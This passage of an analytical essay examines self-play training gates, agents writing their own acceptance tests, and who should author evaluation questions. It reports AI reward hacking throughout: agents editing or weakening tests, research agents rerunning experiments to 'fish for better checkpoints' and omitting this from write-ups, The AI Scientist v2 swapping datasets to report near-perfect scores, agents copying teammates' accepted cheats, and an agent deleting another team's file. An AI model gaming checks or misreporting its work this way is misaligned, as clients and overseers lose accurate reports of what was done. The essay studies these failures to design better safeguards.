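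### The same rewards with and without a gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this gate on such tasks in *Survive or Collapse*, using one 4-billion-parameter model to both propose and solve them. When they switched the gate off, the system accepted anything it could parse as a task.

The solver's reward was calculated in one of two ways. The first compared its answer with the program's true output. The second didn't use the program's output. Instead, the solver answered 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 answers that matched it. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

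| Gate | Basis of proposer's reward | Basis of solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
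| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

In Python, the solver improved in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default when either the gate or the reward fails. The table doesn't support the claim about the reward, because with the gate on, the solver did almost as well when neither reward used the true output.

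Accurate marking failed without the gate because some Python programs have no predictable output. Suppose a program puts three words in a set and prints them as a list. Python may order them differently on each run, so even a solver that makes no reasoning errors has to guess among six orders. It will be right about one time in six, which gives the proposer a reward of about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a clear program that the solver gets right half the time.

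The experiment doesn't show that every reward needs a gate. The paper's formula gives the proposer the full reward of 1 for a task that nobody can solve, whereas Absolute Zero gives nothing when every attempt fails. Absolute Zero's rule would discourage impossible tasks, but it would still reward the three-word program whenever at least one guess was right.

The twin language has only 15 operators and works with whole numbers, so a valid program always has exactly one answer. In this language, a solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy without a gate. A solver rewarded for agreement still got much worse, so unpredictable outputs can't be the whole cause of the collapse. Each figure for the twin language comes from 150 test problems, so chance alone could easily move it by four points. The falls to 38% and 18% are too large to be due to chance, but the rises to about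 60% are less certain.

### Why bad tasks can earn more than good ones

Suppose the solver answers a clear but difficult task 16 times. Ten answers are right, and the other six are all different. Under the agreement reward, each right answer earns 10/16 and each wrong one earns 1/16, for an average of 0.41. Rewarding agreement helps here because training makes the right answer more common, and the solver can only agree with itself more often by reasoning more reliably.

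Now suppose the task is a program whose output nobody can predict:

1. The answers are mostly different, but four of the 16 happen to be an empty list. Those four earn 0.25 each, and an answer that appears only once earns 0.0625.
2. Training makes the empty list more common. The task gives the solver no reason to prefer another answer, so nothing pulls it back.
3. Eventually all 16 answers are an empty list, and each earns 1. The bad task now pays more than twice as much as the clear one.
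4. Every answer earns exactly the average, so training has no differences to learn from and can't correct the habit.

Because the same model answers every task, it may start giving stock answers to clear programs too. In the Python runs without a gate, the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, because nearly all the solver's answers matched each other but almost none were right. The model learned this exploit from the reward, which doesn't require planning.

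### When the proposer had the true answers

Rewarding the proposer on true outputs sped up the collapse when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The solver therefore reaches full agreement sooner, after which its reward no longer depends on being right.

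This is hard to reconcile with their claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. Both could be true at different stages of training if the habit of agreeing first forms on clean programs, and ambiguous ones earn the most reward once the solver has a stock answer.

Another explanation is the proposer's reward. A proposer scored against true outputs gets the most reward for tasks the solver gets wrong, so it may learn to find tasks where the solver's most common answer is wrong. The solver would then be trained to agree on wrong answers. A proposer scored against its own claimed outputs, which may be wrong, gets less accurate feedback about the solver's mistakes. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the programs each proposer wrote early in training.

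The effect also needs to be replicated, because it is a difference in speed between Python runs that both ended near zero. In the twin language, the solver reached 38% accuracy with the proposer scored on true outputs and 18% with the other proposer.

### What happens when the gate leaks

The researchers also let a fixed share of the failed tasks through the gate at random. In these runs, the solver was rewarded for agreement and the proposer was rewarded based on its own claims. When the share was 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the share was 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. A broader score, which included easier and different problems, did not fall below its starting level until the share reached 70%.

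The sudden fall is easier to understand if the proposer changes too. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposed tasks should fail the check. A 40% leak lets 24 of them into training with the 40 good tasks, so 38% of the training tasks are bad. If the proposer drifts until 90 of every 100 should fail, the same leak lets in 36 bad tasks with 10 good ones, and 78% are bad. A fixed set of tasks can't drift this way. Pu and colleagues cite research in which training on fixed tasks kept most of its benefit with up to 15% of the marks wrong.

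Anyone monitoring self-play should compare the solver's reward with its real accuracy on a sample of current training tasks. The reward can be high even during a collapse, and a broad average of test scores can fail to reveal one. If people have to do the checking, a sample of 100 tasks would usually measure accuracy to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to notice the gap between reward and accuracy growing from 0.16 to 0.44.

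Test scores can also be slow to drop when the gate weakens partway through training. In one run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failed tasks. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42%, compared with 67.4% in the strict run. The same leak did much less harm when it was there from the start. Leaks that begin later may be more dangerous, or results may vary a lot from run to run.

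Under a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool late in training, and the solver stopped learning once it had exhausted the tasks already there. Loosening the gate gave worse results, so the researchers suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### What different gates can certify

| Gate | What it can establish | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | It works and gives a repeatable output | The task may teach nothing useful |
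| Proof checker | The solution meets the written specification | The specification may leave out something important |
| Demonstration by the proposer | The task is possible | The instructions may omit a detail |
| Source document | The question has a basis in outside material | The question or answer may misuse it |
| Majority vote | Many of the solver's answers agree | They may share a mistake |
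| Model as judge | The judge prefers one answer | The preference may be mistaken |

Even a check that runs a program can miss flaws if it doesn't test carefully. A program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random will give the same result on two runs half the time. With five runs, the chance that all the results match falls to 1 in 16. Running the program is still probably much better than asking a model to judge the text of a task, since language models have a poor record at predicting disputes from Polymarket's rules.

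A program can also supply the answers. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes training in which a model writes tasks and an interpreter labels them. This training roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fresh exam. The system filters the tasks but doesn't train the model that writes them to do so, so there is no task-writing reward to exploit. However, a comparison using the same amount of data didn't show that repeating the loop caused the improvement.

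In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the proposer writes formal specifications and the solver writes code with a proof that the code meets them. A proof checker covers every input that the specification allows, not just a few test cases. But if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

For agents that use apps or move around a simulated world, the proposer can show that a task is possible by doing it first, as Alice did in the earlier experiments. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) saves the state the proposer reaches and rewards the solver for reaching a matching one. In a simulated household, its agent completed 85% of tasks, compared with 24% for a version of R-Zero that used the solver's most common final state as the answer. Part of that lead came from rewarding partial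 progress as well.

A demonstration doesn't guarantee that the instructions are complete. If the proposer pays Ana $20 and writes "Pay Ana for lunch", a solver that sends $18 may fail because the instructions left out the amount. The proposer's difficulty reward is highest when half the attempts succeed, so it could reward such omissions. The researchers also warn that their check measures whether the agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate.

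### Questions based on documents

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a question and takes the answer from a document that the solver can't see. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero and 40.7% for Absolute Zero. In a separate test of the documents' effect, SPICE reached 43.9% with them and 40.7% without.

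SPICE's validity check is weak. It counts a question as valid if a program can read its format, and the paper describes no separate check that the document supports the answer. One example in the paper shows that a question can have a readable format but an inaccurate answer. From a passage about eclipses, the proposer invented a planet whose moon orbits at 374,000 km and asked for the distance to its star. The answer key gives 149.6 million km, the passage's figure for the distance from Earth to the Sun, but the correct calculation gives about 149.7 million. The question was multiple choice, so the nearest option was still right. If it had asked for an exact number, a grader using the key would have marked the correct answer wrong.

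SPICE also shows that the proposer's reward matters when training is stable. With documents in every run, changing only that reward raised the average from 40.7% to 44.9%, an effect at least as large as that of the documents.

### Majority votes on harder questions

R-Zero's majority-vote labels became less accurate as its questions got harder, and only 63% were correct by the third round. *AERO* (2026) reports a similar decline in another system, where majority votes were correct only 35% of the time by the fifth round.

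Huang and colleagues keep a question only if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the most common one, which serves as the label. Without this filter, the model's average fell from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% in general reasoning. But the filter also discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, where the label is probably most reliable. The solver has little left to learn from those questions, and the ones it most needs labels for are those where the most common answer is least reliable.

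In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use a majority vote in arithmetic instead of the proposer's own answer, because the proposer has the same weights as the solver and is just as likely to be wrong. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%. But they acknowledge that there is "no safeguard" on the questions and that training can reinforce an error the model makes consistently.

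An example in their paper shows how that could happen. The proposer asks for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The solver gets 3.69 for the division, keeps only the 3 and answers 235. If most attempts rounded down the same way, the vote would reward 235 and penalise the exact answer.

For programming tasks, the proposer instead writes five tests and earns a reward of 1 if the solver's code passes some but not all of them. If it wrote four sound tests and one with a wrong expected output, correct code would pass only four, and the proposer would earn the full reward every time. The paper doesn't report this happening, but the reward gives the proposer no reason to fix a bad test.

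### When no program can check the answer

No program can decide whether advice is wise or a story is good. A model could judge its own work, but Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, found that such a judge can end up approving work regardless of its quality. They repeatedly trained models on the models' own code. In the clearest case, a model accepted more and more of its code while its benchmark accuracy fell.

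A gate only helps if it accepts a larger share of good work than of bad. Suppose 70% of a model's programs are sound. If the gate accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the rest, 87.5% of the accepted programs are sound. If it accepts 95% of both, the figure is 70%, the same as with no gate. Fixed outside checks, such as whether the code compiles, kept more of the code runnable, but code can compile and still do the wrong thing, and every model ended up below its starting point.

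A fixed outside judge can't drift with the solver, but it stops being useful once it can't tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps training the judge without relying on the judge's own scores. The judge learns to prefer the solver's answer to the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. It also learns to prefer an answer assembled from smaller subtasks to one written in a single attempt.

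J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the two systems it was compared with got worse after two rounds. But nobody checks whether the preferred answer in each pair is really better. An answer assembled from subtasks might just be longer, and the judge would then learn to score longer answers higher. The judge also started as an existing answer-scoring model, so the system had some outside judgement from the beginning.

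Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and the solver first answers without the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely the solver would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint. For an answer of *T* tokens, the measure is

δ = (1/*T*) Σ [log *P*(token without hint) − log *P*(token with hint)],

where each probability also takes account of the tokens before it. A δ of 0.05 means that the hint makes a typical token about 5% less likely. The proposer earns more for a larger δ, with penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. The solver then trains to prefer the answer it gives with the hint to the one it gave without it.

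δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the hint improves the answer. A hint to answer a tax question in rhyme, for example, could produce a large δ. A hint can also give away the answer, so the solver copies it instead of learning to reason. G-Zero's gate keeps only the half of pairs with the lowest δ, discarding those for which its proposer is rewarded most. It also removes answers that are repetitive or much longer than the original.

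The gate made little difference. After one round of training, the average score rose from 33.95% to 34.96% with the gate and to 34.65% without it. After two rounds, one model had gained about 1.5 points overall and another about 1.1. G-Zero did better than R-Zero, which lowered both models' averages, but G-Zero was also one of the two systems that declined after two rounds in Chu and colleagues' longer test.

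The G-Zero paper proves that an idealised version of the system can get close to the best possible performance if its training is broad enough and the answer with the hint is nearly always better than the one without. The system doesn't check the second condition, but people could by comparing 200 pairs of answers without knowing which answer in each pair used a hint. If they preferred the hinted answer only about half the time, the solver would be learning from preferences that are little better than random.

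## Agents that write their own acceptance tests

A weak check during training can teach a model bad habits. In deployment, when an agent may have written the check for its own work, a weak check lets a faulty product reach the client.

### A wrong function that passes both its tests

Suppose a delivery company asks a coding agent for a function that returns the median of a list of delivery times, along with tests to show that it works. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. The agent writes this in Python:

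```python
def median(times):
    return sorted(times)[len(times) // 2]
```

To find the median, the function sorts the list and returns the entry halfway along. The agent tests it on 30, 10 and 20 minutes, where it returns 20, and on 50, 10, 40, 20 and 30 minutes, where it returns 30. Both answers are right, so the agent reports that the job is done. It only tried lists with an odd number of entries, so it missed that for 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes the function returns 30 when the median is 25.

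A third test might not have helped. If the agent treats the higher of the two middle values as the median of an even-length list, it will write 30 as the expected answer for the last list, and the function will pass again. Models also score higher on their own benchmarks by repeating the mistakes they made in the answer keys.

When the agent writes a weak test from scratch, the company has no original to compare it with. If the company had supplied a test that expected 25 and the agent had changed the number to 30, the company could discover the tampering by comparing the file with its own copy.

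### How often self-written tests miss faults

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software over several stages, compares the agents' own tests with hidden ones. The agents tend to stop working once their own tests pass. Of the stages that ended this way, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%, partly because agents kept building on faulty code. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. They repaired it in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it.

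Some of the agents' tests covered every requirement and still missed faults. One reason is that a test can check the right behaviour against a wrong expected result, as in the third median test.

In 367 stages, the agent's own tests were still failing when it stopped. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed, usually without checking by running the tests on the original code. The agent may have believed this every time, but if it can decide which failures count, it controls the test's resolution as well as its wording.

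Agents working on public software projects often write no tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. About half of those that changed code under test included no changes to the tests. The projects' existing tests ran only 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java, and 27.0% in Python. Even these figures overstate how well the changes were checked, because a test can run a faulty line and still pass.

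The tests that agents write often contain few explicit checks. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, analysed 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit assertions. An assertion is a line that compares a result with its expected value. The analysis looked for patterns in the text, so it doesn't show that 80.2% of the tests were useless. A test without an assertion still fails if the program crashes, and a change to a test's set-up may need no new assertion.

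Agents also use mocks heavily, which are stand-ins for real components. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes. Mocks are useful for tasks such as testing a payment page without charging anyone. But if a mock bank approves every request, the test will pass even if the real bank would reject the request as badly formed.

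A better way to judge tests is to break the program on purpose and see whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026) grades agents' test writing partly this way. Someone with a correct median function could replace it with the agent's faulty version, run the agent's two tests and see that both still pass. In the benchmark, better models wrote fewer but more precise tests.

How much an agent tests is poor evidence that its work is sound. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that, across six models, test writing spanned 43% of an agent's steps on problems it failed to solve and 38% on those it solved. Harder problems probably need more testing, so this doesn't show that writing tests did any harm.

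### Altered tests and other cheating

Researchers have seen coding agents edit expected values or delete failing tests, but it is unclear whether agents do this more often than people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a large comparison of the two, couldn't settle this. Its method could detect when a test lost all its assertions, but it counted any edited assertion as one removed and one added. Changing the expected value in the median test from 25 to 30 would therefore look the same as a legitimate update.

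*EvilGenie* (2025) makes altered tests easier to study by giving agents a folder containing the tests. The agents can edit the tests, or write a program that looks up the expected answers instead of working them out. The benchmark holds back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. A solution that passes the visible cases and fails the hidden ones might be a cheat or an honest mistake that the visible cases missed, so a researcher would still have to read the code.

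How often current agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

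The tracker doesn't measure how models write questions, because Gray Swan's researchers write the tasks. A model with a low score could still write weak tests for its own code through misunderstanding alone.

Whether agents cheat also depends on the rule for accepting work and on whether they see other agents' cheats accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, with no earlier submissions to copy, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The tests in these experiments were supplied to the agents, but the results suggest that rejecting bad work may not be enough by itself to prevent cheating when agents can see one another's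 attempts.

Complaints from users give little idea of how common this is, because people choose which incidents to post and can't report weak tests they haven't noticed. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 45 of the reports as test tampering and 87 as metric spoofing.

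### Agreeing on the criteria before work starts

In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which the agent doing the work must agree with another agent on what counts as success. A planner first turns a short request into a product specification. Before each stage, a generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". The generator then writes the code, and the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. If the work falls below the threshold on any criterion, the stage fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

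The generator still writes the first draft of its own acceptance test, which gives it some control over what gets tested, but the evaluator can propose changes.

Anthropic compared the three-agent system with a single agent by asking each to write a program for making simple video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. Its contracts were detailed, and the one for the level editor had 27 criteria.

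This was one comparison, run by the engineer who built the system. Besides the evaluator, the system had a planner that expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, and it had far more computing time than the single agent. A fairer test would give the single agent the same specification and computing time.

Even with the roles separated, the evaluator was too lenient in early runs. It found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for decisions he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Anthropic found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator's standard therefore came partly from a person, which may matter as much as separating the roles.

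With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only after the generator finished it. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the model could do reliably alone. But on a harder task, building a program for composing music, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound, which a test that checked only the button's state would have missed.

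An outside check can also keep an agent from making needless edits. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had three Claude models review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, the models had no test that could show there was nothing to fix. Haiku left the code unchanged in 9 of 25 runs, and Sonnet and Fable never did. Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of its 25 runs. When an external checker first looked for rule violations and found none, the agents made no edits in any of 75 runs. The instruction to "fix" a correct change may have prompted some of the needless edits, and five pull requests is a small sample.

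### Research agents that choose how to measure success

An agent that runs a whole research project may choose the dataset, the metric and the result to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. A method had to learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

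First, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, whose names and order gave no clue to their difficulty. When the list included the best existing score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it didn't. Easy datasets raise a method's accuracy, but they don't necessarily make it look better than earlier work. If the best existing method already scores 97%, a new one can beat it by at most three percentage points. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of runs. This doesn't help its score, but it lets whoever orders the list choose which datasets it is tested on.

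Luo and colleagues then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that an honest method could expect at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and its papers didn't always mention this. The researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test data. A random sample would have kept the wrong labels, so the near-perfect scores probably came from tests the system had generated itself. Luo and colleagues think its internal feedback favoured quick routes to high scores, which would mean the system exploited the evaluation without planning to deceive anyone.

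The systems' choice of metric was more arbitrary than self-serving. Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid metrics and arranged the wrong labels so that one gave a lower score. When the prompt listed a particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. In three of those 20 runs it reported only the higher-scoring metric, but The AI Scientist v2 twice reported only the lower-scoring one, so the pattern could easily be chance.

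The clearest bias was in which experiment the systems chose to pursue or report. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between methods and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% before the reversal. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%. In both systems, the step that picks an experiment has access to the test scores, so their developers could remove this bias by hiding the scores until after the choice.

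A reader could seldom tell from the finished paper that a project was flawed. When Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the papers, it told flawed projects from sound ones with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also gave it the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, about three-quarters of the projects it flagged would be sound.

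Newer models also select their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. The target was the gain from a recent method that people had developed and the models hadn't seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that gain, and Fable's brought no improvement. Both models reported better results because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and selected from the outcomes.

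Repeating a run gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting the average.

The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. The models' stated reasons for the reruns are better evidence of deliberate manipulation than a weak test could provide. Owen and Bye are still unsure how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

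Some safeguards would miss most of these choices. The RewardHackingAgents benchmark (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) records the files an agent opens and the code it edits. These records can reveal that an agent changed the program that calculates its score or read test answers during training. But an agent that picks an easy dataset or reports only its luckiest run may never touch a forbidden file.

### Scoring guides and payment terms

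When work such as design or advice needs a scoring guide, the wording of the guide affects the work even before anyone scores it. For website design, an Anthropic engineer wrote four criteria and gave them to both the generator and the evaluator. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first drafts were better than those the model produced without criteria. A phrase comparing the best designs to museum pieces made the results look more alike, which the engineer hadn't fully expected.

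A model that writes the scoring guide for its own training would influence what it learns. Suppose its guide for answers to medical questions gives four points for a clear summary and six for naming three sources. The model then writes eight answers, all with a clear summary, but only four name three sources. Those four score 10 and the other four score 4. The average is 7, so training weights the higher-scoring answers +3 and the others −3.

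The points for the summary have no effect on training because they raise every score and the average equally. The points for sources are harmful because they teach the model to name three sources more often, whether or not those sources exist. Because the guide gives no points for the correct dose, training doesn't discourage a wrong one. A person checking such a guide should therefore look first for criteria that an answer can meet by a shortcut and for important criteria that are missing, then for criteria that are too generous.

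In paid work, the choice of evaluator can determine whether an agent earns more from careful or careless work. Suppose a marketplace for AI agents pays $500 when an evaluator approves a job. Doing the job properly costs the agent $300 in computing, and the work is always approved, for a profit of $200. A careless version costs $50. If the evaluator approves half of such work, the average profit is also $200 (0.5 × $500 − $50), so careless work is more profitable at any higher approval rate. If the marketplace lets the agent choose the evaluator, the agent needs to find only one that approves careless work more than half the time.

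An agent that drafts the payment terms can be paid for faulty work even if the evaluator is honest. If the terms define the job as complete when the agent's own tests pass, an honest evaluator would have to approve the median function. Under those terms, a client would also have paid for every FeatureArc stage that passed the agent's own tests, including the 47% that failed the hidden tests.

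## Who should write the questions

An agent that drafts its own payment terms decides what it must do to get paid. The obvious remedy is to have someone else write them. The argument for separating the author from the actor, in paid work and elsewhere, rests on three premises:

- The choice or wording of the question affects the payoff.
- The actor wants the payoff.
- Nobody can reliably spot a slanted question before it counts.

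If all of these assumptions are true, an actor that writes its own question will slant it and get away with it. But the assumptions hold much better in some settings than in others.

### How far the argument holds

There is strong evidence that questions affect payoffs. In Yuan and colleagues' study, writing the test added about six points to a typical model's mathematics score. But many questions have no payoff attached, such as the tests a coding agent writes only to find its own bugs. If the client decides on payment some other way, having someone else write those tests would add cost without protecting anyone.

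The argument works even if the actor doesn't want the payoff, as long as its questions tend to favour it, whether through a plan, a habit learned in training or an honest misreading. Yuan and colleagues' models favoured themselves even though nothing rewarded them for it.

This weaker premise extends the argument to more cases but makes separation harder to achieve. Giving the question writer no share of the payoff removes its financial motive, but doesn't prevent misreadings that two instances of one model share. Even a different developer's model may not be separate enough, since the AI judges in Kota's test made many of the same mistakes.

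Before choosing an author, an evaluator can measure how often the proposed author makes the same mistakes as the actor. It could give both the same 200 questions with known answers and look at the ones the actor gets wrong. If the actor misses 40 and the proposed author gives the same wrong answer to 30 of them, the evaluator should look for another author.

Automatic checks can catch some slant before the questions are used. A program can reject a task whose output changes from run to run, and an unrelated model can recompute an answer key. But these checks look at one question at a time, so they miss a set of clear, correctly labelled questions that covers only what the agent does well. Catching that requires comparing the set with something the agent didn't choose. For example, if 30% of a shop's past software faults involved payments but only 2% of the agent's tests do, a simple count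 will reveal the gap. Subtle wording is harder to catch because a checker has to imagine the event that would make it matter.

Finding the slant later may also be enough. An evaluator who discovers a biased benchmark can recalculate the scores. But an exchange can't easily recover money that traders have already withdrawn, nor can a developer easily remove a bad habit that a model has learned. The case for separation is therefore strongest when a lot depends on the question, checks can't cover it, and nobody can reverse the result. A large market with a vague rule and a final payout meets all three conditions, unlike rough tests that an agent writes for its own use.

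### The case for letting the actor write

An agent may know where its own work is weak. Suppose it writes a payroll program that mishandles employees who changed jobs in the middle of a month, and these are one employee in 100. An outsider who tests the program on 20 employees picked at random has a 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, chance of missing the fault. If the agent remembers that it guessed how to handle such employees, it could find the fault with a single test.

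An agent that knows which test would expose the fault can also leave that test out. Current agents may know less about their weak spots than this example suggests. In FeatureArc, agents seldom noticed their errors from earlier stages.

A client can use what the agent knows without letting it write the test. Before accepting the work, the client could ask the agent to list the points it was unsure about, then write tests for those points and some others. To encourage candor, the client could penalize a fault less if the agent had listed it. The client would then need to limit the length of the list, because the agent would have a reason to list everything.

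Scale is another reason to let models write the questions. Suppose a training run has 200 steps and uses 128 new tasks at each. At ten minutes per task, a person would need about 4,300 hours to write them all, which is more than two years of full-time work. The tasks would also have to get harder as the solver improved, so nobody could write them all in advance.

Some tasks may be too hard for people to write, though fewer than are too hard for people to do. Anyone can ask for the factors of a 200-digit number without knowing them, because a program can check an answer by multiplication. Similarly, a mathematician can state a theorem that no human can prove and let a program check the proof. Writing questions is hardest where no such check exists. For example, if a model is better than any person at planning research, people may struggle to tell a hard question about research plans from a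 meaningless one.

The need for many hard questions is a reason to have a model write them, but that model doesn't have to be the agent being scored or paid. Another developer's model can write just as many questions just as cheaply, and if it has similar abilities, they can be just as hard. The agent's only special advantage is what it knows about itself, and it can share that knowledge without controlling which questions finally count.

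### Five candidates compared

| Author | Knowledge | Incentive | Cost | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor | May know its own weak spots | To make the question favour itself | Very low | It already has the stake |
| A rival | Knows the subject, and perhaps the actor's weaknesses | To make the actor fail, fairly or not | Low | The two may trade favours |
| The platform | Has seen earlier disputes | To attract customers and avoid complaints | Moderate | Affiliates and large customers |
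| An independent body | Depends on expertise and access | To protect its reputation, but also to win more work | High | Funding, access and staff who own shares |
| A mixed pool with random draws | Broad | Each author may slant its own part | Moderate | Low, unless the authors are related or cooperate |

Having two rivals each write half the questions doesn't necessarily cancel out their biases. Suppose agents A and B are equally good at the subject, but A leads by 30 points on the questions it wrote, while B leads by only 10 on its own. A wins the whole test by 10 points because it is better at writing questions that suit it. A rival may be more useful as a reviewer, since it has an incentive to point out loopholes in the writer's wording, but someone else then has to decide which complaints are fair.

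A platform can reuse what it learns from disputes. After one argument over whether a test for invited users counts as a release, an exchange could put a standard definition in every later market on product launches. A user who writes one market a year can't spread the effort of careful drafting over many markets. But the platform is a poor choice to write a question when it, or a firm with the same owner, has money on the answer.

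An independent body has no direct stake, but it may still depend on the actor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, warns that an auditor may think future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. It also notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. A body paid by many clients has less to lose by upsetting one of them.

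Parties other than the actor could also capture an independent body. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some AI evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Such ties don't show that anyone skewed a result, but a body's supporters could influence which risks it asks about. That would be a form of selection even if every test the body ran were fair.

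Pooling questions from several authors dilutes each author's advantage, as it did in SILENCER's combined tests. If the actor wrote 100 of the 1,000 questions in a pool and an evaluator drew 50 at random, a 20-point advantage on the actor's own questions would add two points to its total score on average.

Luck matters more in short tests. If the evaluator draws only ten questions and the actor wrote 20% of a large pool, there is about a 3% chance that at least half will be the actor's. Drawing a fixed number from each author removes this risk. The evaluator should set these quotas by developer rather than by model, or a company could increase its share by entering four versions of the same model.

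A mixed pool seems the best choice for ranking agents against one another, because the evaluator can reuse the questions, which spreads out the work of writing them. It makes less sense for a single paid job, where nobody else has written suitable questions. The client is then the natural author, with help from the agent's list of doubts.

### Letting the actor write under constraints

Children who share a cake sometimes let one cut it and the other choose a piece. The cutter expects to get the smaller piece, so it pays to cut evenly. A market could work the same way: the agent writes the question and names a price, and another trader decides who takes which side. Let *q* be the true chance of YES and *p* the price. If both sides know *q*, the other trader will take whichever side is better, so the agent's expected gain on each share is

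−|*q* − *p*|.

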